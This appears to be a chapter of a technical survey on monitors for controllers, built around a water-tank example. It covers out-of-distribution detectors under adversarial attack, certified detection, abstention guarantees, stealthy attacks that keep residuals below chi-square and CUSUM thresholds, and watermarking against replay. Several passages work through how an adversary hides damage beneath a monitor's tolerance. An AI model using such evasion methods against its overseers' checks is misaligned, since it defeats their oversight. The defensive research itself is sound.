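An ensemble score compares several models that learned the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions usually agree where the training data settle the answer, so a large variance between them suggests that the data did not. But agreement doesn't show that the models are right. If they all learned from a log in which the tank's inflow never exceeded 1 cm per step, they will still agree on that limit after somebody has diverted a stream. (Planners can use the same disagreement as a penalty on risky plans.)

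*Conformal p-values* turn any of these scores into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. The designer sets aside n familiar inputs for calibration, and the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as unusual as x) / (n + 1).

If x comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, each of the n + 1 possible ranks is equally likely, and ties only raise p(x), so the probability that p(x) ≤ α is at most α. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.01, the alarm sounds if at most nine of them look at least as unusual as x. As with the betting monitors of the previous section, the guarantee covers only false alarms. The p-value depends only on how x's score ranks among the calibration scores, so an unfamiliar input built to get an ordinary score also gets an ordinary p-value.

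### Why an exact likelihood can mislead

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the images it learned from, even though likelihood seems the most direct of these measures of familiarity. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) discusses several kinds of model with this problem. A well-known case involves CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photos of house numbers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that a popular remedy, training a network on altered images as examples of outliers, also fails on some data sets.

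A detector that flags only low-likelihood inputs can accept an unfamiliar input even if its density model is exactly right. Suppose that familiar inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The log-density of an input is a constant minus half its squared length, so it is highest when all the numbers are zero. But the squared length of a random input averages 3,072 and almost always lies within a few hundred of that. The detector therefore accepts the all-zero input, whose log-density is about 1,536 higher than that of a typical input, although inputs anywhere near zero practically never occur.

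The 2019 paper proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's *typical set*, the region from which nearly all samples come, so that a likelihood can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. This excludes the all-zero input. But an input in which all 3,072 numbers equal 1 has a squared length of exactly 3,072, so its likelihood is typical even though no random draw would look so regular. A typicality test based only on likelihood can't distinguish this input from a random draw. The paper also reports that, for the same pair of data sets, detection can vary drastically between generative models.

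Whether a reading looks unlikely also depends on the units. If the operators recorded the tank's depth as a percentile of past depths instead of in centimetres, every reading would have the same density, so none would look unlikely.

Better scores can correct some of these failures, but all detectors share one limit. A detector that raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs accepts the other 95%, and an adversary who uses only inputs the detector accepts never triggers it. Whether he can do harm with those inputs depends on how well the world model describes them.

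### Unusual inputs and misdescribed inputs

Suppose the tank's operators install a detector that flags depths below 20 cm or above 90 cm, because their log contains few such readings. The world model can be right or wrong about a depth whether or not that depth is unusual, so there are four possible combinations.

| | World model is right | World model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The depth is 60 cm and the inflow is 0.5 cm per step. No alarm sounds, and none is needed. | The depth is 60 cm, but a diverted stream has raised the inflow to 5 cm per step. No alarm sounds. |
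| Unusual input | Operators have drained the tank to 5 cm for cleaning, and the inflow is still below 1 cm. The alarm sounds although the proof holds. | The depth is 92 cm, where an old return pipe adds 2 cm per step. The alarm sounds, and it is needed. |

In the return pipe case, the detector does better than a consistency monitor because it raises the alarm at the first reading above 90 cm, whereas the monitor has to wait for the next reading to detect the pipe's effect. The drawback is that the fallback can interrupt safe work, as it does in the cleaning case.

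The diverted stream is the most dangerous case. If the controller adds 4 cm per step, the depth rises from 60 to 69, 78, 87 and then 96 cm, and only the last of these readings triggers the OOD alarm. The fallback then removes 3 cm per step against an inflow of 5 cm, so the level still rises by 2 cm per step and the tank overflows three steps later. A consistency monitor raises the alarm at 69 cm, because that reading is 5 cm above the model's prediction. The tank then overflows sixteen steps later, which gives the operators time to close off the stream.

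Here the OOD detector eventually responded because the departure moved the depth into an unusual range. Other departures may not do this. A detector's output depends only on the input x, while a world model describes what follows x. If an adversary changes what follows x without changing the distribution of inputs, every detector of this kind raises alarms exactly as often as in normal operation, and more training data or a better score would not help. A detector that read pairs of successive depths might notice the change, but it would then be acting as a consistency monitor.

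A classifier can also misclassify familiar inputs even when no one is interfering. A CIFAR-10 classifier from Bitterwolf and colleagues labelled 90.1% of the test photos correctly, so it got about one in ten wrong even though they were the same kind of photos it had trained on. In another test, they gave a classifier for handwritten digits some handwritten letters. They note that no detector should be expected to separate the two perfectly, because even people can't tell some letters, such as i and l, from digits.

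In ordinary use, an unusual input is still useful evidence of error. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, built a generative model of a classifier's features and found that the classifier's mistakes tended to occur where this model assigned a low probability. But this was only a tendency among the errors they studied, and an adaptive adversary has a reason to look for exceptions. The adversary can also create exceptions by disguising an unusual input as a familiar one.

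### Inputs optimized against the detector

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. As a percentage, AUROC is 100 for a perfect detector and 50 for guessing. An AUROC well below 50 under attack means that the detector usually scores the altered unfamiliar images as more familiar than genuinely familiar ones.

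In the tests below, the attacker knows the detector and alters each unfamiliar image so that the detector scores it as familiar as possible. The perturbation limit ε caps the change to each colour value. At 8/255, each value can change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which does not alter what the image appears to show. In some tests the attacker also makes familiar images look unfamiliar. An attacker who has blocked the tank's drain might want this, because each false alarm hands control to the fallback he has damaged.

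In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), up to 47.5% of unfamiliar images altered to evade detection got past a detector based on calibrated confidence. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) proposed ALOE, which trains the classifier on attacked images, both familiar and unfamiliar, and reported improvements of up to 58.4% over the previous best method.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that evaluations of out-of-distribution detectors under attack had been too weak. Some limited perturbations to as little as 1/255, and others attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector. For one defence, OSAD, the AUROC was 81.3 under an attack on the label but 54.4 under an attack on the detector. The AUROC for ALOE's confidence score fell from 84.3 to 28.7 when both familiar and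 unfamiliar images were attacked at 8/255. They also proposed their own method, ATD, which trains a separate network to tell familiar from unfamiliar features, using attacked familiar images, attacked outliers and artificially generated outlier features.

HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, trains a single classifier to be confident on familiar images, to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images, and to change its output as little as possible when either kind is attacked. In their two-dimensional example, training against attacks on the familiar data alone protected those points but left the detector open to attacks on unfamiliar ones, and training against attacks on the unfamiliar data alone did the reverse.

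*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a defence that needs no retraining. The table compares it with the other methods on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with all results averaged over several collections of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Source | No attack | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both kinds attacked |
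|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ATD | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 94.3 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| ATD, retested | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 88.0 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| Outlier exposure (trains on outliers without attacks) | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| HALO | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 91.1 | 79.6 | 61.8 |
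| ROSS with a decision-boundary score | Stoica and colleagues | 86.6 | 58.8 | not reported |

The two detectors that do best without an attack fail completely when the attacker alters both kinds of image, so performance without an attack is a poor guide to choosing a detector for adversarial use. The two results for ATD also show how much a detector's score depends on the test. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used different collections of unfamiliar images and trained ATD without the extra data its original version had used. One easy collection, the handwritten digits of MNIST, raised ATD's average to 48.9. ATD scored 95.5 on that collection and averaged about 40 on the other five.

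HALO's average also includes easy cases. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection that resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes, its AUROC fell from 83.4 to 67.5 when the unfamiliar images were attacked, and to 48.9 when both kinds were attacked. When CIFAR-100 was instead the familiar data, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested scored above 50 with both kinds attacked. They name this poor performance on more complex data as the main limitation of current methods.

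ROSS relies on the idea that scores are more stable around familiar inputs than around unfamiliar ones, which *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had used in a detector called PRO. PRO searches for the small change that lowers the score most. ROSS instead adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and scores each copy. Let M be the median of these scores and D their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The final score is

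min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/D),

where higher means more familiar, T is a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With T = 0.6, M = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, a spread of 0.05 gives a score of 1.0 and a spread of 0.01 gives 1.8. An input with M below T gets no bonus, because some very unfamiliar inputs have scores that are low but stable.

The amount of noise controls a trade-off. Stoica and colleagues measured it for a version of ROSS based on the entropy of the classifier's output:

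| Noise level | AUROC without attack | AUROC with unfamiliar images attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

At the highest noise level, the attack makes little difference because the detector was already not much better than guessing.

An AUROC of 58.8 offers less protection than it may suggest, as results at a fixed threshold show. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best version of ROSS in the first table accepted 82% of the attacked unfamiliar images and 40% of the unaltered ones. This threshold still flags one familiar input in 20, so a controller that read ten inputs per second would call its fallback every two seconds on average. To make false alarms rarer, the designer would have to loosen the threshold and accept even more attacked inputs.

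These figures may also be too optimistic. In the main evaluation, the attack targeted the underlying score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, at 4/255 with five noisy copies, and found this attack weaker than the standard one. That may mean ROSS is hard to attack, or only that a better attack remains to be found. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks. Running several detectors in series does not remove the problem if one input can fool them all.

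### Certified detectors

A certificate does not depend on how strong the testers' attack was. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers, called GOOD, for which they can compute an upper limit on the confidence over *all* permitted changes to an image. They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each colour value with the range of values the attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer.

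Suppose one unit in the network computes 2a − b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.01. Without an attack, the output is 0.7. The output is largest when a is largest and b is smallest, which gives 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73, and smallest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. The next layer takes this range as its input. The final limit holds for every permitted attack, but it may be looser than necessary, because the method combines worst cases in different units that no single image could produce together. For the chimpanzee photo, one GOOD classifier's confidence provably stays below 22.7% when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by up to 0.01.

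Bitterwolf and colleagues use such limits to compute a *guaranteed* AUROC, which no attack that changes the unfamiliar images by at most ε can push lower. With house numbers from SVHN as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, the guaranteed AUROC was 97.3 at ε = 0.03, close to 8/255, and the classifier still labelled 96.3% of house numbers correctly. However, house numbers look very different from photos of animals and objects. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the version they consider the best compromise guaranteed only 42.3 against CIFAR-100, even at a smaller ε of 0.01. It scored 85.6 without an attack. A stricter version guaranteed 54.2 but scored only 70.0 without an attack.

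These guarantees are modest, but an uncertified detector trained with outlier exposure fell from 92.4 to 11.0 when attacked within the same limit. A low guarantee doesn't prove that a detector is weak. ACET, an earlier defence that trains on attacked outliers, had a guaranteed value of zero but scored 74.5 against the same attacks. It may be robust, or the attacks may have missed its weak points.

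Later work reduced the drawbacks of certification. Meinke and colleagues combined provable robustness for OOD detection with high classification accuracy, and prevented confidence from growing without limit far from the training data. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) provides certificates for any network architecture without additional training. These certificates hold for changes to an image whose total size (ℓ2 norm) is limited, instead of changes limited at each colour value.

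All of these certificates assume that the attacker starts from a given image and changes it only slightly. They are useful against someone who can add a little noise to a camera's signal. But that limit doesn't apply to an adversary who can place a new object in front of the camera, or to an optimizer that can choose which states to visit.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines more generally when a detector trained only on familiar data can come close to the best error its family of rules allows, whatever unfamiliar data arrive later. For the setting in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, it proves that, under certain conditions, this is possible if and only if the family contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that classifies every input as unfamiliar.

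The tank helps to explain why a smaller family of rules fails. Suppose that familiar depths lie between 40 and 80 cm and that the available rules flag every depth above some cut-off. A cut-off of 85 cm works if the unfamiliar readings are at 95 cm. If they are at 20 cm, no cut-off can flag them without also flagging every familiar depth. The best compromise then depends on how common the unfamiliar readings are, which can't be learned from the familiar data. Also flagging depths below a second cut-off would solve this case, but not one in which the familiar depths form two separate ranges with unfamiliar depths between them. Each richer family still fails on some arrangement of depths until it includes practically all rules.

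If a family contains all rules, a learner can flag every input it has not seen before. This learner never misses an unfamiliar input, provided that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. It may be practical for a gauge that reports whole centimetres, because there are only 101 possible readings and a long log will contain almost all of the familiar ones. It is useless for a camera, because practically every new photo differs from all earlier ones and the learner would raise false alarms constantly.

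Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as highly pessimistic and relax one of its requirements. *Uniform* learnability means that a single amount of data is enough for every problem in a class, while *non-uniform* learnability lets the amount depend on the problem. This change turns several negative results into positive ones. However, the designer may not know in advance how much data is enough, which is a serious drawback if an adversary influences which problem the detector faces.

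### Guarantees for systems that may abstain

A system that may abstain can have a guaranteed limit on its errors even if an adversary chooses its inputs freely. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a learner that receives labelled training examples from a distribution P and then a batch of unlabelled test inputs. An adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system may choose the test inputs. The learner gives few wrong answers on them and rarely abstains on inputs from P.

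In a simplified version, suppose that the safe depths of a tank form a single interval with unknown ends, and engineers have labelled depths from 30 to 80 cm as safe, and 10 cm and 95 cm as unsafe. Every interval that fits these labels includes 50 cm and excludes 97 cm, so the system classifies 50 cm as safe and 97 cm as unsafe. Some of these intervals include 85 cm and others don't, so the system abstains there. If the safe depths do form a single interval, the system never gives a wrong answer, whichever depths an adversary chooses.

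The system rarely abstains in ordinary operation. Suppose n labelled depths and one new depth are all drawn from P. The system abstains on the new depth only if it is the lowest or highest safe depth of all n + 1, or the unsafe depth nearest to the interval on either side. At most four depths meet this condition, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. The probability of abstaining is therefore at most 4/(n + 1), or about 0.4% for n = 1,000, provided that the labelled depths include some safe ones.

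The bound on abstention does not apply to the adversary's inputs. If he chooses only depths between 80 and 95 cm, the system abstains every time. A controller that abstains hands over to its fallback, so the adversary can keep the fallback running for as long as he likes. The guarantee means that he attacks the system's availability rather than its safety, which is an improvement only if the fallback can handle the situation.

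The result of Goldwasser and colleagues has three conditions. First, the correct rule has to belong to a class of bounded *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the rules in the class can be, though the paper also gives guarantees for cases where no rule fits perfectly. Second, in the basic setting, the learner sees the whole batch of test inputs before it answers, whereas a controller usually has to act on each input as it arrives. The paper also proves guarantees for generalization beyond the batch. Third, the same rule has to give the correct answers in training and in testing. An adversary who diverts a stream changes the correct answer for a familiar depth, so the guarantee no longer applies. Abstention therefore protects against unfamiliar inputs, even cleverly chosen ones, but not against familiar inputs that the world model no longer describes correctly.

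In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner instead tests a sample of unlabelled inputs as a whole. If the sample passes, the learner outputs a classifier with a certificate that its error on the new distribution is low. The sample must pass with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several kinds of classifier, including halfspaces (which divide inputs by a flat boundary), intersections of halfspaces, and decision trees. These algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are uniformly distributed strings of +1s and −1s, which is rarely true of sensor logs from a real plant.

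Here the system abstains on every input or on none. It should seldom abstain when the distribution is unchanged, but a changed distribution may fail the test even if the classifier would still have worked well. A certificate of low error applies to the average over the new distribution, so it offers little protection against an adversary who needs only one mistake.

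## How much harm fits below the alarm threshold

Gauge readings never match a model's predictions exactly, so a monitor on a real plant has to ignore small mismatches. Control engineers call the difference between the measured and predicted values the *residual*, and their detectors raise an alarm when residuals are larger than noise can plausibly explain. A *stealthy attack* keeps the monitor's statistic below its alarm threshold, so the harm it can do depends on how much mismatch the designers chose to tolerate.

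### From a false-alarm rate to a threshold

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare two standard detectors for linear systems with normally distributed noise. In both, a Kalman filter supplies the prediction. This algorithm estimates the state of the plant by correcting the model's forecast with each new reading. The detectors then reduce the residuals r of all m sensors to a single number,

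z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, now for residuals, and with one gauge it is simply (r/σ)².

The *chi-square test* raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold. In normal operation, z follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the false-alarm rate that the operators accept determines the threshold. For one gauge and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63, which corresponds to a residual of 2.58σ. If the residual of the water tank's gauge has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the alarm sounds when a reading is more than 1.29 cm from the prediction.

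The test judges each reading separately, so it never adds up a long series of moderately large residuals. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, does. It starts from S = 0 and updates

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

at every reading. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and S returns to zero. The constant b is an allowance for ordinary noise. The average of z in normal operation is m, so b has to be larger than m, or the sum would drift up to the threshold without any attack. No simple formula gives τ. Murguia and Ruths divide the possible values of S into a finite number of levels, calculate how many readings the sum takes on average to reach the alarm level in normal operation, and adjust τ until this number is the one the operators want. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is 100 readings.

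### What the attacker can do with the tolerance

Both calculations assume that residuals come from noise. Murguia and Ruths also consider an attacker who knows the plant, the filter and the detector, reads the true measurements as they arrive, and can replace all of them. The attacker can calculate the residual that the true reading would cause and replace it with any residual that the detector accepts. Against the chi-square test with one gauge, the attacker can set the residual to any value up to 2.58σ at every reading without raising an alarm.

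Tightening the threshold causes many more false alarms. Halving the tolerated residual from 1.29 to about 0.64 cm would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% of readings to one in five. Loosening the threshold to cut the rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the tolerated residual only to 1.65 cm.

How far the hidden error grows depends on the plant. In the case of one state and one gauge, the error in the filter's estimate that the attack causes changes from one step to the next according to

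e(k+1) = F·e(k) − L·a(k),

where a is the residual chosen by the attacker, L is the weight that the filter gives to new readings, and F is the factor by which the plant shrinks or amplifies a deviation in one step. Take L = 0.5 and a constant residual of 1.29 cm, so that the attack contributes 0.64 cm per step. If F is 0.9, deviations die out by themselves and the hidden error levels off at 6.4 cm. With F = 1, as in a tank that simply keeps whatever water it has, the error reaches 6.4 cm after ten steps and 64 cm after a hundred. With F = 1.1, it is about 10 cm after ten steps and 7.5 metres after fifty.

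A cumulative sum would catch this attack, because z would be 6.63 at every reading, compared with its normal average of 1. But if the attacker holds z exactly at b, the sum never rises. For b = 1.5, the attacker can still sustain a residual of 1.22σ, about half of what the chi-square test permits. This figure does not depend on the threshold τ.

The tank shows the same thing without any noise. Its detector uses a common variant of the cumulative sum that adds up the size of the mismatch instead of its square. At each step, the mismatch is the change in the gauge reading minus the amount of water that the controller added. The designers subtract an allowance of 1.5 cm, which covers 1 cm of rain and half a centimetre of gauge error:

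S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |mismatch| − 1.5).

Suppose no rain falls, the gauge works perfectly, and the controller tries to hold the depth at 80 cm. An adversary then takes control of the gauge signal and lowers the reported change by 1.5 cm per step. At each step, the controller adds 1.5 cm of water to make up for the apparent loss. The true depth rises by 1.5 cm, the reported depth stays at 80 cm, and the mismatch is exactly 1.5 cm, so S remains at zero. After ten steps the gauge still reads 80 cm, but the true depth is 95 cm. Any switch to the fallback that relies on the same gauge will therefore happen when the water is 15 cm deeper than intended.

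The hard-bound monitor derived from the tank's proof would have raised an alarm at the first step, because no permitted inflow explains a loss of 1.5 cm. But that monitor assumes exact readings, and a gauge with errors of half a centimetre would set it off constantly.

With an alarm threshold of 3 cm, the adversary could hide 18 cm in ten steps by using the 1.5 cm allowance at every step and adding the 3 cm once, in a single larger step. Over a hundred steps, the adversary could hide 153 cm, more than the tank can hold. Reducing the allowance to 1 cm would limit the ten-step total to 13 cm, but then a rainy day would use up the whole allowance and ordinary gauge errors would cause false alarms.

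### Measuring a detector by the damage it permits

Researchers have usually reported how many attacks a detector catches. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) show in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* how misleading this measure can be. They attacked a room-sized water treatment plant in which a pump doses acid to control the water's pH. When they falsified the pH readings to keep the pump running, a single-reading test and a cumulative sum both raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped, only the cumulative sum raised an alarm. The cumulative sum also detected every random attack they tried, so its detection rate was 100%.

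An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can design a new attack to stay below each threshold, so the detection rate is always zero. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and compare it with the expected time between false alarms. For the same time between false alarms, the better detector is the one that keeps this deviation smaller. They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because an operator can easily interpret "one false alarm per hour", whereas a rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision.

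The choice of physical model greatly affected how quickly an undetected attacker could damage the plant's filter membranes, which happens when the water's pH falls below 5. With a linear model of the process, the attacker could reach that level in less than three minutes. The most detailed nonlinear model, which predicted the pH more closely, delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it.

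In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by making the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. The inlet closed when the reading reached 0.8 m and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attacker had to hide 0.3 m of water. The single-reading test missed this unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative sum prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The 20 attacks lasted 40 minutes on average, and the result does not bound the harm from longer ones, because the attacker can use the allowance at every step.

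Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic from a working water utility with more than 100 controllers. Many of its signals moved together, and a model that predicted each signal from its own past values and those of a correlated signal reduced the largest deviation an attacker could hide. This helps only if the attacker controls just one of the two signals.

The control algorithm can also limit the damage. In simulations of a power grid that should run at 60 Hz, the attacker manipulated a generator's power while the frequency sensor remained accurate. With a proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz indefinitely. A proportional-integral controller, which also reacts to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. The attacker could still cause a larger deviation for a short time, and Urbina and colleagues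 note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators beyond repair. The integral term did not help when the attacker falsified the sensor readings instead, because the controller was then correcting an error that did not exist.

### Attacks on drones and rovers

In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) tested whether attackers could learn the alarm threshold, using eight drones and ground rovers, three real and five simulated. The detectors added up the difference between predicted and actual behaviour over a short window and raised an alarm if the total exceeded the threshold. The thresholds had to be high because wind, friction and overshooting all cause harmless differences. In one example, the accumulated error in a vehicle's roll angle had to exceed 91 degrees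 within 2.6 seconds to raise an alarm.

The attacker in this study did not know the vehicle's detailed physical properties or its mission. He could observe its control inputs and outputs, tamper with several sensors, and replace onboard software libraries, but could not alter the firmware. An automated procedure used these observations to reconstruct the detector's model, window and threshold, typically within five to seven missions.

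Small falsifications, each within the detector's tolerance, pushed a drone more than 160 metres off course on a 5 km mission. Intermittent delays to gyroscope readings disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its orientation. Some rover missions took at least 65% longer under attack, and some drone missions at least 30% longer. Dash and colleagues also found that the detectors' models were least accurate when a vehicle changed modes, for example from steady flight to landing. An attacker who waited for such a change could do more without being detected, and could make a drone crash as it landed. A tolerance that is reasonable on average may therefore be far too large when a small error does the most harm.

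Defences have improved since, at least in how vehicles recover. Dash, Li and colleagues report in *PID-Piper* that vehicles using their recovery system completed 83% of missions under attack and never crashed. With an earlier method, 13% of missions succeeded and 37% ended in a crash or a stall. They say the system also limits stealthy attacks, but the mission figures do not measure by how much.

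### Can a better test close the gap?

All ten mismatches in the tank example had the same sign, a pattern the cumulative sum does not take into account. Without an attack, errors should be positive about as often as negative, and ten in a row would have the same sign by chance only once in 512 tries. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) builds a detector, CUSIGN, on this idea. In its simulations, attacks that did not change the alarm rate of an ordinary cumulative sum did push CUSIGN's alarm rate outside its normal range.

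In the tank example, an adversary who expects the sign test can lower the reported change by 1.5 cm on a random half of the steps and raise it by a tiny amount on the others. The signs then look balanced, but he still hides about 7.5 cm in ten steps, half of what he could hide without the test.

A long run without alarms can also suggest an attack. If a detector normally raises a false alarm on 1% of readings, the chance of no alarm in 500 readings is below 1%. A careful attacker therefore allows an occasional alarm, and some of the work that Murguia and Ruths discuss defines a stealthy attack as one that leaves the alarm rate almost unchanged.

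Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, asked how much damage an attacker can still do whatever test the defender uses. They measure stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step between the attacked and the normal measurements, which also determined the detection delay of the betting monitors. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its chance of missing the attack below a fixed limit can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) as the number of steps k grows. This requires the divergence per step to be at most ε.

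For a system with one state and a gauge that reads it directly, their bound is

P′ ≤ P + (d − 1)·σ², where d is the larger solution of d = 1 + 2ε + log d.

Here P is the average squared error of the filter's estimate without an attack, and P′ is its long-run value under attack. The residual's variance is σ² without an attack, and the attack increases it by a factor of d. The equation for d comes from setting ε equal to (d − 1 − log d)/2, the divergence between two normal distributions with mean zero and variances dσ² and σ². Among all residuals with a given average square, independent and normally distributed ones are the hardest to tell from ordinary noise, so no other attack with the same ε can cause a larger error.

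The table gives the bound for several values of ε. The delay is for the best possible sequential test with α = 0.05, which takes about 3.0/ε steps. The last column uses the tank's σ of 0.5 cm.

| ε | Steps to an alarm | Added squared error, in units of σ² | Typical size of the added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.065 | 0.13 cm |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.23 cm |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.44 cm |
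| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.94 cm |

These errors are tiny compared with the 15 cm in the earlier example because the attacker in Bai and colleagues' model can change the commands that reach the plant but not the measurements that come back. If the water rises, the gauge shows it. An attacker with ε = 0 can do no damage of this kind. The theorem does not apply to an adversary who falsifies the gauge's readings. The bound also concerns the long-run average squared error of an estimate, so it does not exclude a brief large deviation, which may be enough to violate safety.

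Bai and colleagues show that the bound is exact for this simple system by constructing an attack that reaches it. The attack adds carefully shaped random noise to the controller's commands. The attacker gains nothing by also knowing the plant's state or measurements, so keeping them secret would not reduce the worst case.

Later work has extended this approach. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) uses the frequency spectra of the signals to derive formulas for the trade-off and the worst attacks. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) uses the same distance to detect false offsets in noisy linear systems.

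### Replayed readings and a secret signal

An attacker who controls the sensors can replay recorded readings instead of calculating plausible ones. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed. While it did so, it played back sensor values recorded during normal operation, so the operators and any software that relied on those values received readings that indicated a healthy plant.

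Recorded values come from the real plant, so they contain realistic noise and follow the physical model. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains when a chi-square test can still detect a replay. At first, the filter's estimate differs from the one it had at the time of the recording. If this difference grows, the residuals grow with it and the test eventually raises an alarm. If it dies out, the residuals return to normal and the test can no longer detect the replay. The difference tends to die out in well-damped control loops, which engineers normally want.

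Mo and Sinopoli developed a defence called *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to each command. The real plant responds to this signal, while a recording contains only responses to an earlier one.

In the tank, suppose that the controller tosses a coin at every step and adds 0.5 cm more or 0.5 cm less water than it otherwise would. With an honest gauge, the detector knows the result of the toss and includes it in its prediction, so only noise remains in the residual. During a replay, the controller calculates its ordinary commands from the recorded readings, so these match the recording. The coin tosses do not match. The residual is now

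noise + (old toss) − (new toss).

The detector multiplies each residual by the new toss and averages the results. The average is close to zero without an attack and close to −0.25 during a replay, because the new toss then always appears in the residual with the opposite sign. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an average of −0.25 after 16 steps is four standard errors from the value expected without an attack.

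The watermark makes control worse because the controller is adding a disturbance to its own plant. If the tank's designers halve the watermark to 0.25 cm, the added variance falls to a quarter, but the detector needs 64 steps instead of 16 for the same confidence. The watermark also uses up part of the safety margin, because the tank's proof limits the controller to 4 cm per step, including the watermark.

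Designers therefore look for the watermark that makes detection easiest for a given loss of performance. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) measures the loss with the standard quadratic cost of linear control theory, which penalizes deviations and control effort. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that the best controller for this cost stays the same whatever the strength of the watermark. This makes the loss easy to calculate and may explain why most research has kept to this setting. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear plants and bounds how far the watermark can move the plant's output. To keep the design manageable, it omits the filter's estimation error from the loss calculation. This approximation is reasonable only if the controller does not react too strongly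 to that error.

Watermarking is effective against a replay, but much less so against other attacks. The adversary who hid 15 cm of water subtracted 1.5 cm from live changes in the reading instead of using a recording. Those changes still contained the response to every coin toss, so the average in the watermark test would stay near zero. The attack of Bai and colleagues adds noise to the controller's commands without removing anything from them, so the watermark reaches the plant as usual. With a diverted stream or an optimizer inside the controller, the gauge still reads correctly, so the watermark has no false recording to expose.

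The tosses also have to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands on their way to the plant can calculate the response to each toss and add it to his recording. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant into an unsafe state while the residual stays at zero apart from noise.

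## Departures that no monitor on the same sensors can see

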